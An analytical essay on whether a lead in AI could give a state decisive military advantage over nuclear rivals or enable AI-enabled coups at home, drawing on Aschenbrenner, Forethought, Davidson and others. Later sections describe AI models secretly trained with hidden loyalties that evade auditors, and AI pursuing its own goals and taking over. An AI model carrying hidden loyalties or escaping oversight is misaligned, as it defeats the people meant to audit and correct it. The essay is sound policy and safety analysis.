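A country that destroys a great power's army in a surprise attack may still face that power's nuclear weapons. Goldstein and Salib note in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) that nuclear deterrence played a central part in keeping the United States and the Soviet Union out of total war. To dominate a nuclear-armed rival, a leader in AI would have to prevent nuclear retaliation as well as win on the battlefield. Aschenbrenner thinks a country with superhuman AI could do both, perhaps with a lead of only months.

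### Aschenbrenner's argument

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that a country that falls behind in weapons such as stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles can make up for it with other strengths. He doesn't think this is true of superhuman AI, because billions of automated scientists and engineers would take the leader through decades of military research in a few years. Robots would also build factories, so the leader would have more weapons as well as better ones.

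Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superhuman AI could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's lead over Iraq in military technology in the Gulf War of 1991, which he estimates at 20 to 30 years. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to prepare its defences, but the ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, 292 coalition troops and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000.

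That would follow if military technology advanced ten times as fast as usual, which is roughly the pace he imagines, with a century of advances in less than a decade. But even at that speed, the present American lead over China would be far too short, as it is for Kokotajlo's 30-year threshold. The Gulf War also provides little evidence about controlling a country, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons and the coalition left its government in power.

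Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead of months could be enough depends on a rapid intelligence explosion that makes the leader's AI substantially superhuman before its rival's. He suggests that the first superhuman systems could be decisive even before the leader deployed them widely. They might shut down the rival's military by hacking, threaten its leaders and their families with small drone swarms, or design bioweapons that target particular ethnic groups.

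None of this would work as well against a rival that had also reached superhuman AI by then. Aschenbrenner expects that if the United States led China by two months, both countries would develop new military technology so quickly that it would repeatedly upset deterrence. He calls this extremely volatile and wants a lead closer to two years so that the United States has time to slow down and make its AI safe.

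Aschenbrenner also assumes a lead of about two years when he claims that the leader could disarm a nuclear power. In his scenario, better sensors would find submarines and mobile missile launchers, and millions of mouse-sized drones would infiltrate the rival's territory and sabotage its weapons. Robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Most of this requires making things in enormous numbers, which would probably take much longer than a few months. Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows the limits of science and that many practical obstacles could slow progress.

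### What a lead of one or two years might achieve

Some American developers make a more modest claim for a lead of this length. In *2028* (2026), Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening controls on chips and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models. China would then have to wait until 2029 or 2030 for AI as good as the American models of 2028. Anthropic thinks this would give democracies time to set the rules for AI, attract more allies and gain leverage over Beijing in trade and AI governance. It objects to calling the competition a "race" because the word suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good.

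Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from the controls it recommends, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. The lead it wants is about 1.3 to 4 times as long as the present one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has gone further. Amadori and colleagues quote his hope that democracies could turn superior AI into a lasting advantage, an "eternal 1991". They also quote Aschenbrenner's plan to offer China a deal once the United States is clearly winning. China would accept limits on the spread of the technology, and in return the United States would share the technology's peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs.

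American officials have been less specific. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended to Congress a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and the government's 2025 AI Action Plan calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the race (both quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). Neither statement specifies how long a lead the country needs or what it could do with one.

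### How many steps ahead a leader must be

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage. They divide AI capability into numbered levels. Supporters of a race seem to assume that at some level, the leader can dominate everyone else, including a rival one level behind. But if progress is fairly continuous, a one-level lead may never be enough, and the leader might need to be at level 30 while its rivals are at level 15.

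They do not define the size of a level, but it could be one doubling in the length of the tasks AI can complete, which currently takes about four months. China would then be about two levels behind the United States, and a lead of 15 levels would equal five years of progress at the current pace. If progress became ten times as fast and China stayed six to nine months behind, the gap would be 15 to 23 levels. Aschenbrenner could therefore be right even if a decisive advantage takes many levels, but only if the follower's delay in months does not shrink as progress speeds up. Kokotajlo withdrew his own argument because he had wrongly assumed that the delay would not shrink.

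Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons why rivals might stay close. Returns to extra computing power and data may diminish, which would make it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. Rivals can also steal the leader's models. On a common five-level scale of computer security, AI companies are generally at level two or three, and only level five would stop a determined attack by a well-resourced state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a company could reach level four or five within a few months.

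A state that expects a rival to dominate it may also sabotage the rival's data centres or attack them with missiles. Either could stop work there almost immediately. The leader would therefore have to protect its project when others had the most reason to attack it.

Even if the leader got far enough ahead, it might lose control of its AI. An intelligence explosion would leave little time for caution. If the systems pursued their own goals, or if people gradually handed over decisions to them, no government would have a decisive strategic advantage.

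Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider none of these points conclusive. AI might help companies protect themselves, for example, and gains from better algorithms might not diminish in the same way. They use a simple game between two countries to express how much the points should matter, giving better outcomes higher numbers.

| Outcome for a country | Value according to supporters of a race | Value after Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's objections |
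|---|---|---|
| It races and its rival does not | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Its rival races and it does not | 0 | 0 |

They lower the value of racing alone because the prize is less certain, and the value of a mutual race because it makes catastrophes more likely. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these numbers, a country that can't influence its rival does at least as well by racing as by holding back. If the rival holds back, it gets 3 either way. If the rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The case against racing therefore depends on another of their arguments, that racing makes a rival more likely to race. A country that can persuade its rival to hold back gets 3, instead of the 1 it would get from a mutual race.

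### Turning better AI into military power

A lead in AI may take years to produce a stronger army. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe (2023), who studied earlier technologies with uses across the whole economy, such as electricity. Ding and Dafoe consider it rather unlikely that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On this view, AI may bring important gains, but military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. A country with better models would still have to build those weapons and train its forces to use them, and slow progress in robotics limits how much AI could speed this up.

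Anthropic expects much faster adoption. It claims that a government could field a new capability in targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating drone swarms "in weeks, not years". This is plausible when the improvement is a software update to existing weapons, but much less so when it requires new ones. Anthropic also agrees with part of Ding and Dafoe's argument, warning that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster than the democracies do.

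Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that AI could help to produce weapons even if robotics does not improve, because aerospace companies spend much of their money on engineers, lawyers and other office staff. At two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development accounts for 28% to 48% of spending, and administration and sales for another 21% or 22%. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could reduce the cost of developing and manufacturing military hardware by a factor of ten.

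This would matter because stopping a missile currently costs more than building one. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. If the interceptor's price fell to $100,000, the leader could afford to build more interceptors than its rival could build missiles.

Pimpale's figures do not fully support this conclusion. If AI did all the research and administration for free, the launch companies would still have 31% to 51% of their present costs, so their products would be only two to three times cheaper. To reach a tenth of present costs, they would also have to cut production costs by between two-thirds and four-fifths. Pimpale thinks some of this is possible, since engineering and testing account for most of the cost of many components. But a tenfold reduction would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile, and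 his example requires a hundredfold reduction.

Pimpale also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same. A rival six to nine months behind in AI would soon have cheaper engineering too, and could use it to build cheaper missiles and decoys. His argument therefore applies to a large and lasting gap, and gives little support to the idea that a country could disarm a rival with comparable AI.

### Disarming a nuclear power

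A nuclear power can deter an attack as long as it could still strike back with devastating force afterward, which strategists call a secure second-strike capability. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, told 80,000 Hours that AI probably won't eliminate this capability. They argue that in disputes between nuclear powers, the side that cares more and will accept more risk usually wins, even if the other is richer or has a stronger army. North Korea still resists pressure from the United States and South Korea, whose combined economies are a thousand times the size of its own. That is ten times the income gap that Sytsma counted as extreme.

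To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy the rival's weapons, block the launch orders or intercept the missiles in flight. It would have to find the weapons before it could destroy them, and submarines are the hardest to find. Seawater blocks radar, the oceans are noisy, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine data from sonar, satellites and magnetic sensors to detect faint traces of submarines. But the attacker would need a vast number of underwater drones and sensors, including some in waters the rival could defend. The rival could also jam the attacker's signals or play recordings of submarines as decoys.

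AI is better suited to finding mobile launchers, the trucks that carry some Russian and Chinese missiles. American intelligence agencies probably collect more images and intercepted signals than their analysts can read, and AI could search them for launchers. The rival can respond with simple countermeasures, such as covering roads with netting, building dummy trucks or driving the real ones faster.

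Pimpale is more optimistic about the attacker's chances. He expects large groups of radar and laser satellites to expose submarines and launchers, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to stop the missiles that survive. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which would reduce deaths in the target country from tens of millions to tens of thousands and might make leaders more willing to strike. The United States is working on several of these technologies, but it does not plan to launch the first of its new radar satellites until 2028. Rivals would have years of warning about such projects.

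Even a very effective first strike would be a gamble. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think a 95% effective strike would leave the basic situation unchanged (Rodriguez, 2026, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*). If the rival had 400 warheads, 20 would survive. The table adds a missile defence with an 80% chance of stopping each surviving warhead.

| Share of 400 warheads destroyed | Warheads left | Average number that get past the defence | Chance that at least one does |
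|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 8 | More than 99.9% |
| 95% | 20 | 4 | 99% |
| 99% | 4 | 0.8 | 59% |
| 99.75% | 1 | 0.2 | 20% |

Lalwani expects the hit rate of American defences to fall sharply against many missiles at once, so an 80% success rate is generous. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system that could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

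The table also treats warheads as separate targets, although a single submarine may carry as many as 200. If the rival had six submarines at sea and the attacker had a 95% chance of destroying each, there would be about a one-in-four chance that at least one escaped. That submarine might carry enough warheads to destroy most of the attacker's large cities.

The attacker also can't rehearse a simultaneous attack on all of a rival's weapons, though it can practise tracking its own submarines. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to be certain where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Suppose the system estimated a 99% chance of success, but the president thought there was a one-in-ten chance that it had missed a hidden weapon. The president would then put the chance of success at about 89% at most, and failure could kill millions of people.

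Winter-Levy and Lalwani are less confident about a very fast takeoff. If the leader's AI improved faster than its rival could adapt, the rival might be vulnerable for a short time. Similarly, for part of the period from the 1960s to the 1980s, the American navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than its own and had to pass through narrow straits. But it was never good enough to make a first strike safe. Even in a fast takeoff, the leader's armed forces would need time to test new methods and change their plans.

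### Attacks on command networks

Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to weaken a nuclear deterrent. Nuclear forces depend on networks that detect attacks and carry orders. The American system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars and command centres. An attacker that has to find submarines and launchers one by one has many chances to fail, but a single successful intrusion might delay orders to much of the force. Even a short delay could give the attacker time to find and destroy more weapons.

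An attack of this kind would face serious obstacles. Nuclear networks are probably among a country's best-protected systems, and they use many separate channels and different software. An attacker would probably need access for a long time, and if the rival noticed the intrusion, it might think a nuclear strike was about to begin. The attacker also could not test its malicious software on the real network, only on a model based on what it knew of a highly secret system. A rival with similar AI could search its own networks for flaws, with much better access than any outsider.

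A successful intrusion might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if a nuclear attack appears to have destroyed the country. The letter may contain an order to strike back. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation automatically if the country's leadership appeared to be gone.

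### A weaker deterrent without a safe first strike

Near-human-level AI might make nuclear weapons less secure without making a first strike safe. It could search existing satellite images and intercepted messages to narrow down where launchers might be. Rivals might not notice, because the leader would not have to build anything new. Pimpale doubts that an attacker could completely take over an early-warning system, but thinks one could use software flaws to confuse or delay warnings, or to make people trust them less.

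Winter-Levy describes two schools of thought on whether such partial success would matter. One, common among academics, holds that destroying 90% of a rival's weapons makes little difference because the remaining 10% would still be devastating. The other, which has long guided American policy, holds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If a rival believed that the United States could limit its losses in this way, American threats would be more credible.

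On the second view, even a modest lead in AI could give a state some bargaining power in a crisis. Its rival would probably respond by hiding its weapons better and building more of them. The rival might also let lower-ranking officers order a launch, or plan to launch as soon as its sensors indicated an attack. These changes would protect its ability to retaliate but make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

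A lead in AI might provoke a war even if it could not give the leader a decisive advantage. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) think it is unclear whether a decisive strategic advantage is technically possible, but warn that foreign governments might start a war to prevent one. Similarly, in the framework of *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the nuclear risks that countries will take depend on both actual technological progress and their beliefs about it.

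### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) propose using this fear to keep any country from getting too far ahead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, they argue that states should deter one another from building superhuman AI by threatening to sabotage any attempt. They call this mutually assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutually assured destruction. A state could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think deterrence would cost less and be less likely to fail than a race.

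If the threat worked, it would help preserve parity, because no country could safely move from near-human to superhuman AI while its rivals were still behind. The gap Aschenbrenner describes would then not open. A rival could make the threat without equally good AI if it could find and damage the leader's data centres.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect attacks on data centres to slow AI down for a time at most, because researchers could still find better algorithms and engineers could still design better chips. With enough such progress, developers might no longer need large data centres to go beyond today's best models, or might spread the work over many small sites. The rival also has to act before the lead is large, because by then, Pimpale points out, the leader will already have trained the dangerous systems.

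The threat could also start a war. AI companies are likely to improve their security, partly by using AI to repair flaws in their software. If hacking and covert sabotage stopped working, a state could enforce the arrangement only with missiles. It might misjudge where its rival was training its best model and hit the wrong data centre, and the rival might respond with nuclear weapons. Deterrence also works only if each government knows that the others consider superhuman AI dangerous enough to justify an attack. A leader who didn't take the threat seriously would continue development until attacked. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think the idea is worth studying further, because an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war, and they can't tell which risk is greater.

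Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could reduce the danger by credibly promising not to threaten other countries' survival, even if its AI made this easy. It could make public commitments that would harm it if broken, or write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern its AI systems. Such promises are hard to believe, because a government that gained overwhelming power might decide it had more to gain than to lose by breaking its word, and a later government might have different aims. Patell and Guest think the promises could still help if rivals were unsure whether a decisive advantage was possible, or whether the United States would use it against them. A rival that expected to catch up within a few years would need to trust the promise only until then.

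## Whether a lead could overpower courts, soldiers and rival firms at home

Nuclear weapons can deter foreign governments, but they do nothing to stop a president, a general or the head of an AI company from seizing power at home. Courts, legislators, soldiers, officials and rival firms have to do that. In Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that the risk is serious even when several AI companies have similar capabilities. But they think that if everyone had the AI capabilities that help with a coup, a small group would struggle to take over a country, because others could keep it in check.

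The two claims are consistent because companies can have equally good AI without the rest of society having it too. If three companies have equally good internal models, three chief executives have the means to plot, and a president has three possible partners. The judges, legislators and officers who would have to stop them may have no better AI than they would if only one company existed. Some plots need no lead, because they rely on controlling AI that the state already uses.

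### How a minority can win a coup

In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain why small forces can win a coup. Few soldiers want to fight their own comrades, so most side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore try to make their success look certain. They may seize a radio station and announce that the generals support them, or call the commanders together and declare that everyone present has agreed. If nobody objects, each officer concludes that the others have accepted the coup.

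Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could carry out a successful coup even if most of the other soldiers disapproved, as long as those soldiers did not know that others disapproved too. Hirshleifer's contest function counts only the strength each side commits, so it would give such a small force little chance only if the rest of the army fought, and in a successful coup most of the army does not. Likewise, comparable AI does not help a court or company that does not act.

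Military coups are very rare in mature democracies. Davidson worries more about executive coups, in which an elected leader fills the courts and legislature with loyalists and removes limits on their power one at a time, as happened in Venezuela. This can take years, so opponents have time to respond but no obvious moment to act.

Forethought identifies three ways in which advanced AI could make either kind of coup easier. Parity between developers affects them very differently.

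| Risk factor | What the plotter needs | What parity between developers changes |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive access to the best AI | Much better AI than the people who would resist | Removes the advantage over rival developers, but not over institutions without access |
| AI that is openly loyal to one leader | Authority over the AI that the army or government uses | Very little |
| AI with hidden loyalties | Control over training, and auditors who fail to notice | Improves the chance of detection if outsiders can inspect the AI |

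### Exclusive access to the best AI

Exclusive access to an AI model helps a plotter only if the people and institutions that could stop the plot have weaker AI. That gap is probably much wider between a developer and the institutions around it than between two developers. Suppose a company uses a new model for four months before selling it, and a legislature needs another year to approve and install it. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, the company's AI can handle tasks 16 times as long as the legislature's can. The company's advantage over a rival developer four months behind would be only twofold.

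Forethought warns that a few people could have exclusive capabilities by controlling most of the computing power needed to get the best results, even if everyone had the same model.

Access could also become more unequal inside each company. Forethought expects developers to let fewer employees use their most dangerous models. A chief executive, however, might demand unrestricted use in the name of productivity, and a head of state might do so in the name of national security. Human researchers need good models today, but a company whose AI did the research could cut them off. Several companies could then be evenly matched while a handful of people controlled the best AI in each.

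Exclusive access to near-human-level AI would help a plotter less than exclusive access to far more advanced AI. Davidson told AXRP that it is unclear whether exclusive access alone would let a head of state stage a coup, unless AI were so advanced that a few automated factories could quickly build overwhelming weapons. He thinks the obvious use would be to ask the AI how to get loyal systems into the army. If the AI is about as good as skilled professionals, its advice should be about as good as that of the capable human staff presidents already have. The plotter would benefit more from having many copies and from secrecy, since human staff might leak the plan.

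Developers widen the access gap between themselves and the public when they restrict their most dangerous models. In spring 2026 Anthropic called a new model that finds software flaws too dangerous to release, according to Thubron's *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*. OpenAI matched the model's hacking ability within weeks, but everyone else did not gain it, because a company that catches up with a dangerous model has the same reason to restrict its own. The public can therefore remain behind long after rival developers have caught up with each other.

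Forethought supports giving hacking capabilities to defenders first, but wants several parties to monitor this early use in case someone secretly exploits flaws instead of fixing them. If only the developer and the armed forces had the model, a legislature that suspected either of them would have no independent party to consult. Forethought therefore also wants early protection for the governments and independent evaluators that oversee developers.

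### AI that obeys one leader

In AXRP, Davidson describes how a president could gain a loyal army without having better AI than anyone else. The United States rushes to put AI into its armed forces amid tension with China. The president says that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief, just as drones have always followed orders without checking whether they are legal. Critics object that this would make a coup easy, but they lose the argument. The president can then ignore court rulings and use drones to break up protests when human soldiers might have refused.

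The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked why other people would not use their own powerful AI to stop this. Davidson answered that they could not install it on the government's robots. An outside system could analyse the situation and recommend a response, but it would have no legal authority to act. Good AI could still help opponents win the political argument before the robots enter service. After that, a rival company with an equal or better model could do little.

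American law might not prohibit a robot army loyal to the president. Davidson believes the Constitution's framers meant to limit the president's control over the armed forces, but he is not confident that its text would make such an army illegal.

Forethought's report concerns AI that surpasses top human experts, but near-human-level AI combined with capable robots might be enough to create an obedient army or civil service, because the machines would only need to do the work of soldiers and clerks well enough to replace them. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that the best AI was not yet reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.

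Parity between countries could even increase this risk. A government whose rival is only months behind can argue more convincingly that it has no time for safeguards. Forethought expects that fear of a rival, or war itself, will be one of the main reasons armies deploy autonomous weapons too early.

### AI with hidden loyalties

A company's chief executive has no formal authority over the army, so a plot from inside a company would probably have to be secret. Forethought describes a chief executive who orders the company's AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. Those models pass the loyalty on to their successors, and eventually the company's AI designs and runs military systems that will obey the chief executive.

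Davidson thinks this would be very hard to get away with today. Models behave too erratically, companies keep records of training data, and some employees have tools for examining models closely. Even if nobody noticed at first, someone could expose the plot five years later by testing a stored copy of the model with better methods. The company's AI would also have to keep control of hundreds of different military systems while contractors and security officers checked the designs. A president who openly demanded obedient AI would not face these problems.

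Parity between developers is most useful against hidden loyalties in AI systems. If one company is far ahead, only its own AI may be good enough to inspect its models, and that AI may share the hidden loyalty. Davidson told AXRP that two separate companies would provide much of the protection, because they could train their systems independently and check each other's for hidden loyalties. The army could also use both companies' AIs in the same robot, with one controlling it and the other able to shut it down.

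How an army divides control of its robots between two companies' AIs matters a lot. Suppose each AI has a 5% chance of a hidden loyalty, independently of the other. If one AI controls each robot and the other can shut it down, a coup needs both to be disloyal, and the chance of that is 0.25%. If each AI controls half the robots and either half could carry out a coup, the chance that at least one AI is disloyal is almost 10%.

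Forethought recommends buying military AI from enough suppliers that no single one could stage a coup. But Davidson thinks a coup could succeed with 10% of military systems if the other 90% did nothing. Each of four equal suppliers would control 25%. Having several suppliers is therefore a safeguard only if the loyal systems resist or someone can switch off the disloyal ones. Forethought also warns that separate weapons makers might all design their products with the same company's AI, which would give those products the same hidden loyalty or security flaws.

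### Soldiers and officials

Human soldiers and officials are probably the most important check on a coup today, because a plotter needs the help of many of them. Davidson notes that American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect the same of their comrades, and that President Trump has run into friction with the armed forces when he wanted help against protests. Davidson also says that officers who had taken power in Ghana eventually handed it back because people throughout society were so unhappy with how they governed. The soldiers were part of that society, and the country could not function without its cooperation.

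Soldiers, officials and workers can check a leader's power only as long as the leader needs them. A leader with enough capable AI could replace those who refused to cooperate, so mutinies and strikes would no longer be an effective constraint. This would be true even if a rival company had an equally good model.

Rival AI systems of similar quality do more to prevent a coup while AI only advises people. Forethought describes a scenario in which most officers rely on the same AI adviser because it is the best available. Plotters hack it and make it tell everyone at once that the coup already has broad support, the belief that Singh considers decisive. If several advisers were equally good, officers would be more likely to use different ones, and the plotters would have to corrupt them all.

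Developers could also train military AI to refuse illegal orders. Forethought suggests dividing command of autonomous weapons among many officers, or requiring several people to approve an order before a large group of weapons can act on it. More speculatively, it proposes a rule that such weapons may never fire on citizens at home.

The law does not always give a clear answer, however. Filan said on AXRP that he was only 90% sure the US Air Force is constitutional, since the Constitution mentions an army and a navy but no air force. He also noted that the United States exists because people broke British law. Davidson agreed that automating an army would mean deciding in advance which side it would support in a constitutional crisis, and that a strict rule might prevent some good changes as well as coups.

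Letting a court decide would create another danger, because judges could stage a coup with an army that always obeyed them. Forethought suggests that AI could instead predict what judges would decide if acting in good faith, but admits this is less well defined.

### Rival firms and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Davidson knows of no case in which a weapons manufacturer used its own products to seize power. He thinks this is partly because soldiers operate the weapons, and partly because governments buy from several manufacturers, which would have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, so competition between suppliers would matter more.

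Rival AI companies may still fail to act as a check, for instance because they want the same government contracts. A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense in 2026 tested whether one company could limit what a government does with AI when its rivals have similar models.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Amodei says it was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, where agencies used them to analyse intelligence and plan operations. Anthropic refused two uses, mass surveillance of people in the United States and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it would contract only with companies that allowed "any lawful use". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February to comply, according to ASIS International's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove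 AI Security and Safety Guardrails*.

The Pentagon threatened to stop using Claude and to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which Amodei said the government had never done to an American company. It also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies for national defence, to force Anthropic to remove the limits. Amodei called the last two threats contradictory, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. Anthropic refused, and in early March the Pentagon formally applied the label. Thubron reports that defence contractors now have to certify that they do not use Anthropic's models in military work.

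Rivals' models probably made Anthropic's refusal less effective. OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to loosen their safeguards for use on the Pentagon's unclassified systems, according to Scientific American. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another provider without disrupting its operations, which suggests he thought one could take over. The Pentagon then started to remove Claude from its systems.

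The Pentagon could not easily replace Claude, though. It would have had little reason to threaten to compel Anthropic if another company could have taken over at once. An agreement with rivals on unclassified systems does not provide a substitute on classified ones, and it does not show that the rivals accepted the two uses Anthropic had refused.

The more good suppliers a government has, the less any single refusal matters. If four companies had equally good models and each had an independent 70% chance of refusing a request, all four would refuse only about 24% of the time. A refusal by a supplier far ahead of its rivals could matter more, but the government would then have a stronger reason to compel that supplier, and the supplier's own leaders would be a greater danger. Davidson expects that if there are several companies, they will bargain with the president from a weak position.

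Forethought lists terms of service among the safeguards that a government cannot change on its own. The Pentagon could not rewrite Anthropic's terms, but it could stop using Claude. Anthropic's limits would have been more effective if every leading developer had insisted on them or Congress had written them into law.

The Pentagon asked only for lawful uses and was not attempting a coup, but the law can be a weak limit on what AI makes possible. Amodei points out that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

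### Courts and legislatures

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's supply chain risk label in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in California found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the government's action was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). The court did not dispute the California ruling, but held that the law in its own case depended on Anthropic's actions, not its motives.

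The courts restrained the executive to some extent, and no judge needed advanced AI to do it. Early in the dispute the California court blocked a broader government ban on Claude, and the September ruling still lets agencies outside the Pentagon use it. But the appeals court took more than six months to rule, even after expediting the case. At the recent rate of progress, the length of tasks that AI can complete would have about tripled in that time. A coup lasting a few days would be over before a court could hear arguments.

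Hadshar told Qureshi in a December 2025 podcast interview that today's checks and balances developed over centuries to work at human speed. She doubts that they will carry over naturally to AI speeds. Governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use, and cheap AI labour would let them use many more, including against selected opponents. If a ministry's AI produced 1,000 legally doubtful decisions a month and a court could review 100, the backlog would grow by 900 a month, even if the court decided every case correctly. Judges with AI assistants might keep up, but only if they let the assistants do much of the work.

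Judges also depend on other people to carry out their rulings. If the army obeyed the plotters and ignored a court, a better AI model would not help the judges. Forethought suggests that a court could veto unlawful orders to large groups of autonomous weapons. This would help more, because judges could block the orders directly without having to match the plotters' AI.

A legislature can set rules before anyone attempts a coup, but to do so it needs to know what the AI companies and the armed forces have. Forethought recommends that developers share information about their internal models with representatives of all major parties, and with independent auditors who can verify it.

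The appeals court thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to refuse national security work, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A government must be able to rule out such hidden controls to trust its own weapons. But Hadshar points out that a well-meaning company might use a hidden control to switch off systems that a government was using to seize power. Audits that find every hidden control would stop plotters from using them, but would also stop a company from using one to prevent a plot.

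### Giving the checks better AI

*Extreme power concentration*, published by 80,000 Hours, lists several reasons why power might stay spread out without any special effort. Strong commercial competition would give ordinary customers better and better AI. Voters, the media and other groups that have power today will fight to keep it, if they can tell what is happening. People who doubt that AI will obey them may also hesitate to use it for a power grab. Hadshar adds that AI could help large numbers of people to organise, though the same tools would also help plotters.

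AI could also help with ordinary oversight. Legislators could use it to search military contracts for suspicious terms, and auditors could use it to test whether a model hides its abilities. They would not always need the best model, because finding evidence of a plot may be easier than planning one in secret, but they would need access to the relevant records.

Forethought recommends that developers share each kind of capability to a different degree, because releasing everything widely would also help terrorists and hostile states.

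| Capability | Who should have it, according to Forethought | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons research | Few users, with several government bodies overseeing them | Terrorists or hostile states could use it |
| Hacking | People securing critical systems first, others later | Attackers could exploit flaws before anyone repairs them |
| AI research | Employees and outside auditors | Nobody should be able to create hidden loyalties that others cannot detect |
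| Strategy and general office work | The public where possible, otherwise many trusted groups | One faction should not have a much better adviser than the rest |

Sharing a dangerous capability with several trusted groups should make a coup harder without helping terrorists much. Releasing it to everyone would make a monopoly impossible but would also give it to many more attackers, most of whom could do serious damage but not take over a state. Davidson told AXRP that he considers AI-enabled coups a more important problem than AI-enabled terrorism, partly because many people want more power and few want to kill everyone, though he had not thought about the comparison in depth. The two dangers are connected, because a large cyberattack could lead a government to claim emergency powers and rush AI into service, and Forethought expects the least scrutiny at such times.

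80,000 Hours notes that closer government oversight of AI companies would make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. Building data centres in democracies outside the United States would partly avoid this problem, because no single government would control all the computing power.

Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at roughly 10%, a figure he called "very made up". He thinks the safest arrangement would be several competing AI projects under safety and transparency rules. With a single national project, companies could no longer check one another's systems, but he thinks a very carefully designed one could still be safer than the present arrangement. Several companies compete today, but in his view very little constrains their leaders, and no explicit rule stops a president from demanding AI without safeguards.

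## Whether only superhuman leads decide, and what that means for alignment

Davidson's plots all depend on AI that does what the plotters want. People who doubt that a modest lead is decisive can build on this to argue that alignment, which researchers usually see as a defence against an AI takeover, is also something a human dictator would need. The argument has four premises:

1. When rivals have comparable AI, a lead in near-human-level AI is not decisive.
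2. A successful power grab therefore requires a lead in superhuman AI.
3. Superhuman AI is hard to align.
4. A power grab by humans succeeds only if the AI stays loyal to them.

If all of this is right, a human-led power grab can succeed only after someone has solved a hard alignment problem. Until then, the greater danger is that the AI takes over.

Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* briefly makes a similar argument. When the United States built the atomic bomb, its enemies had only ordinary bombs, because there is no slightly worse nuclear weapon that destroys half a city. The essay compares AI to the stealth bomber instead, since a country two years behind would still have AI, only slightly worse. The exception is a hard takeoff, in which the first developer past some threshold gets everything. But everyone the essay's author knows who believes in a hard takeoff is also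 a "doomer", someone who expects advanced AI to end in catastrophe.

The views of one writer's acquaintances are weak evidence. Aschenbrenner, who expects an intelligence explosion but hopes to keep AI safe, is a partial exception. "Slightly worse" also understates a two-year gap. At the 2026 pace, the length of tasks AI can handle would double six times in two years, so the leader's AI could handle tasks 64 times as long as its rival's could.

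### Power grabs that need no lead

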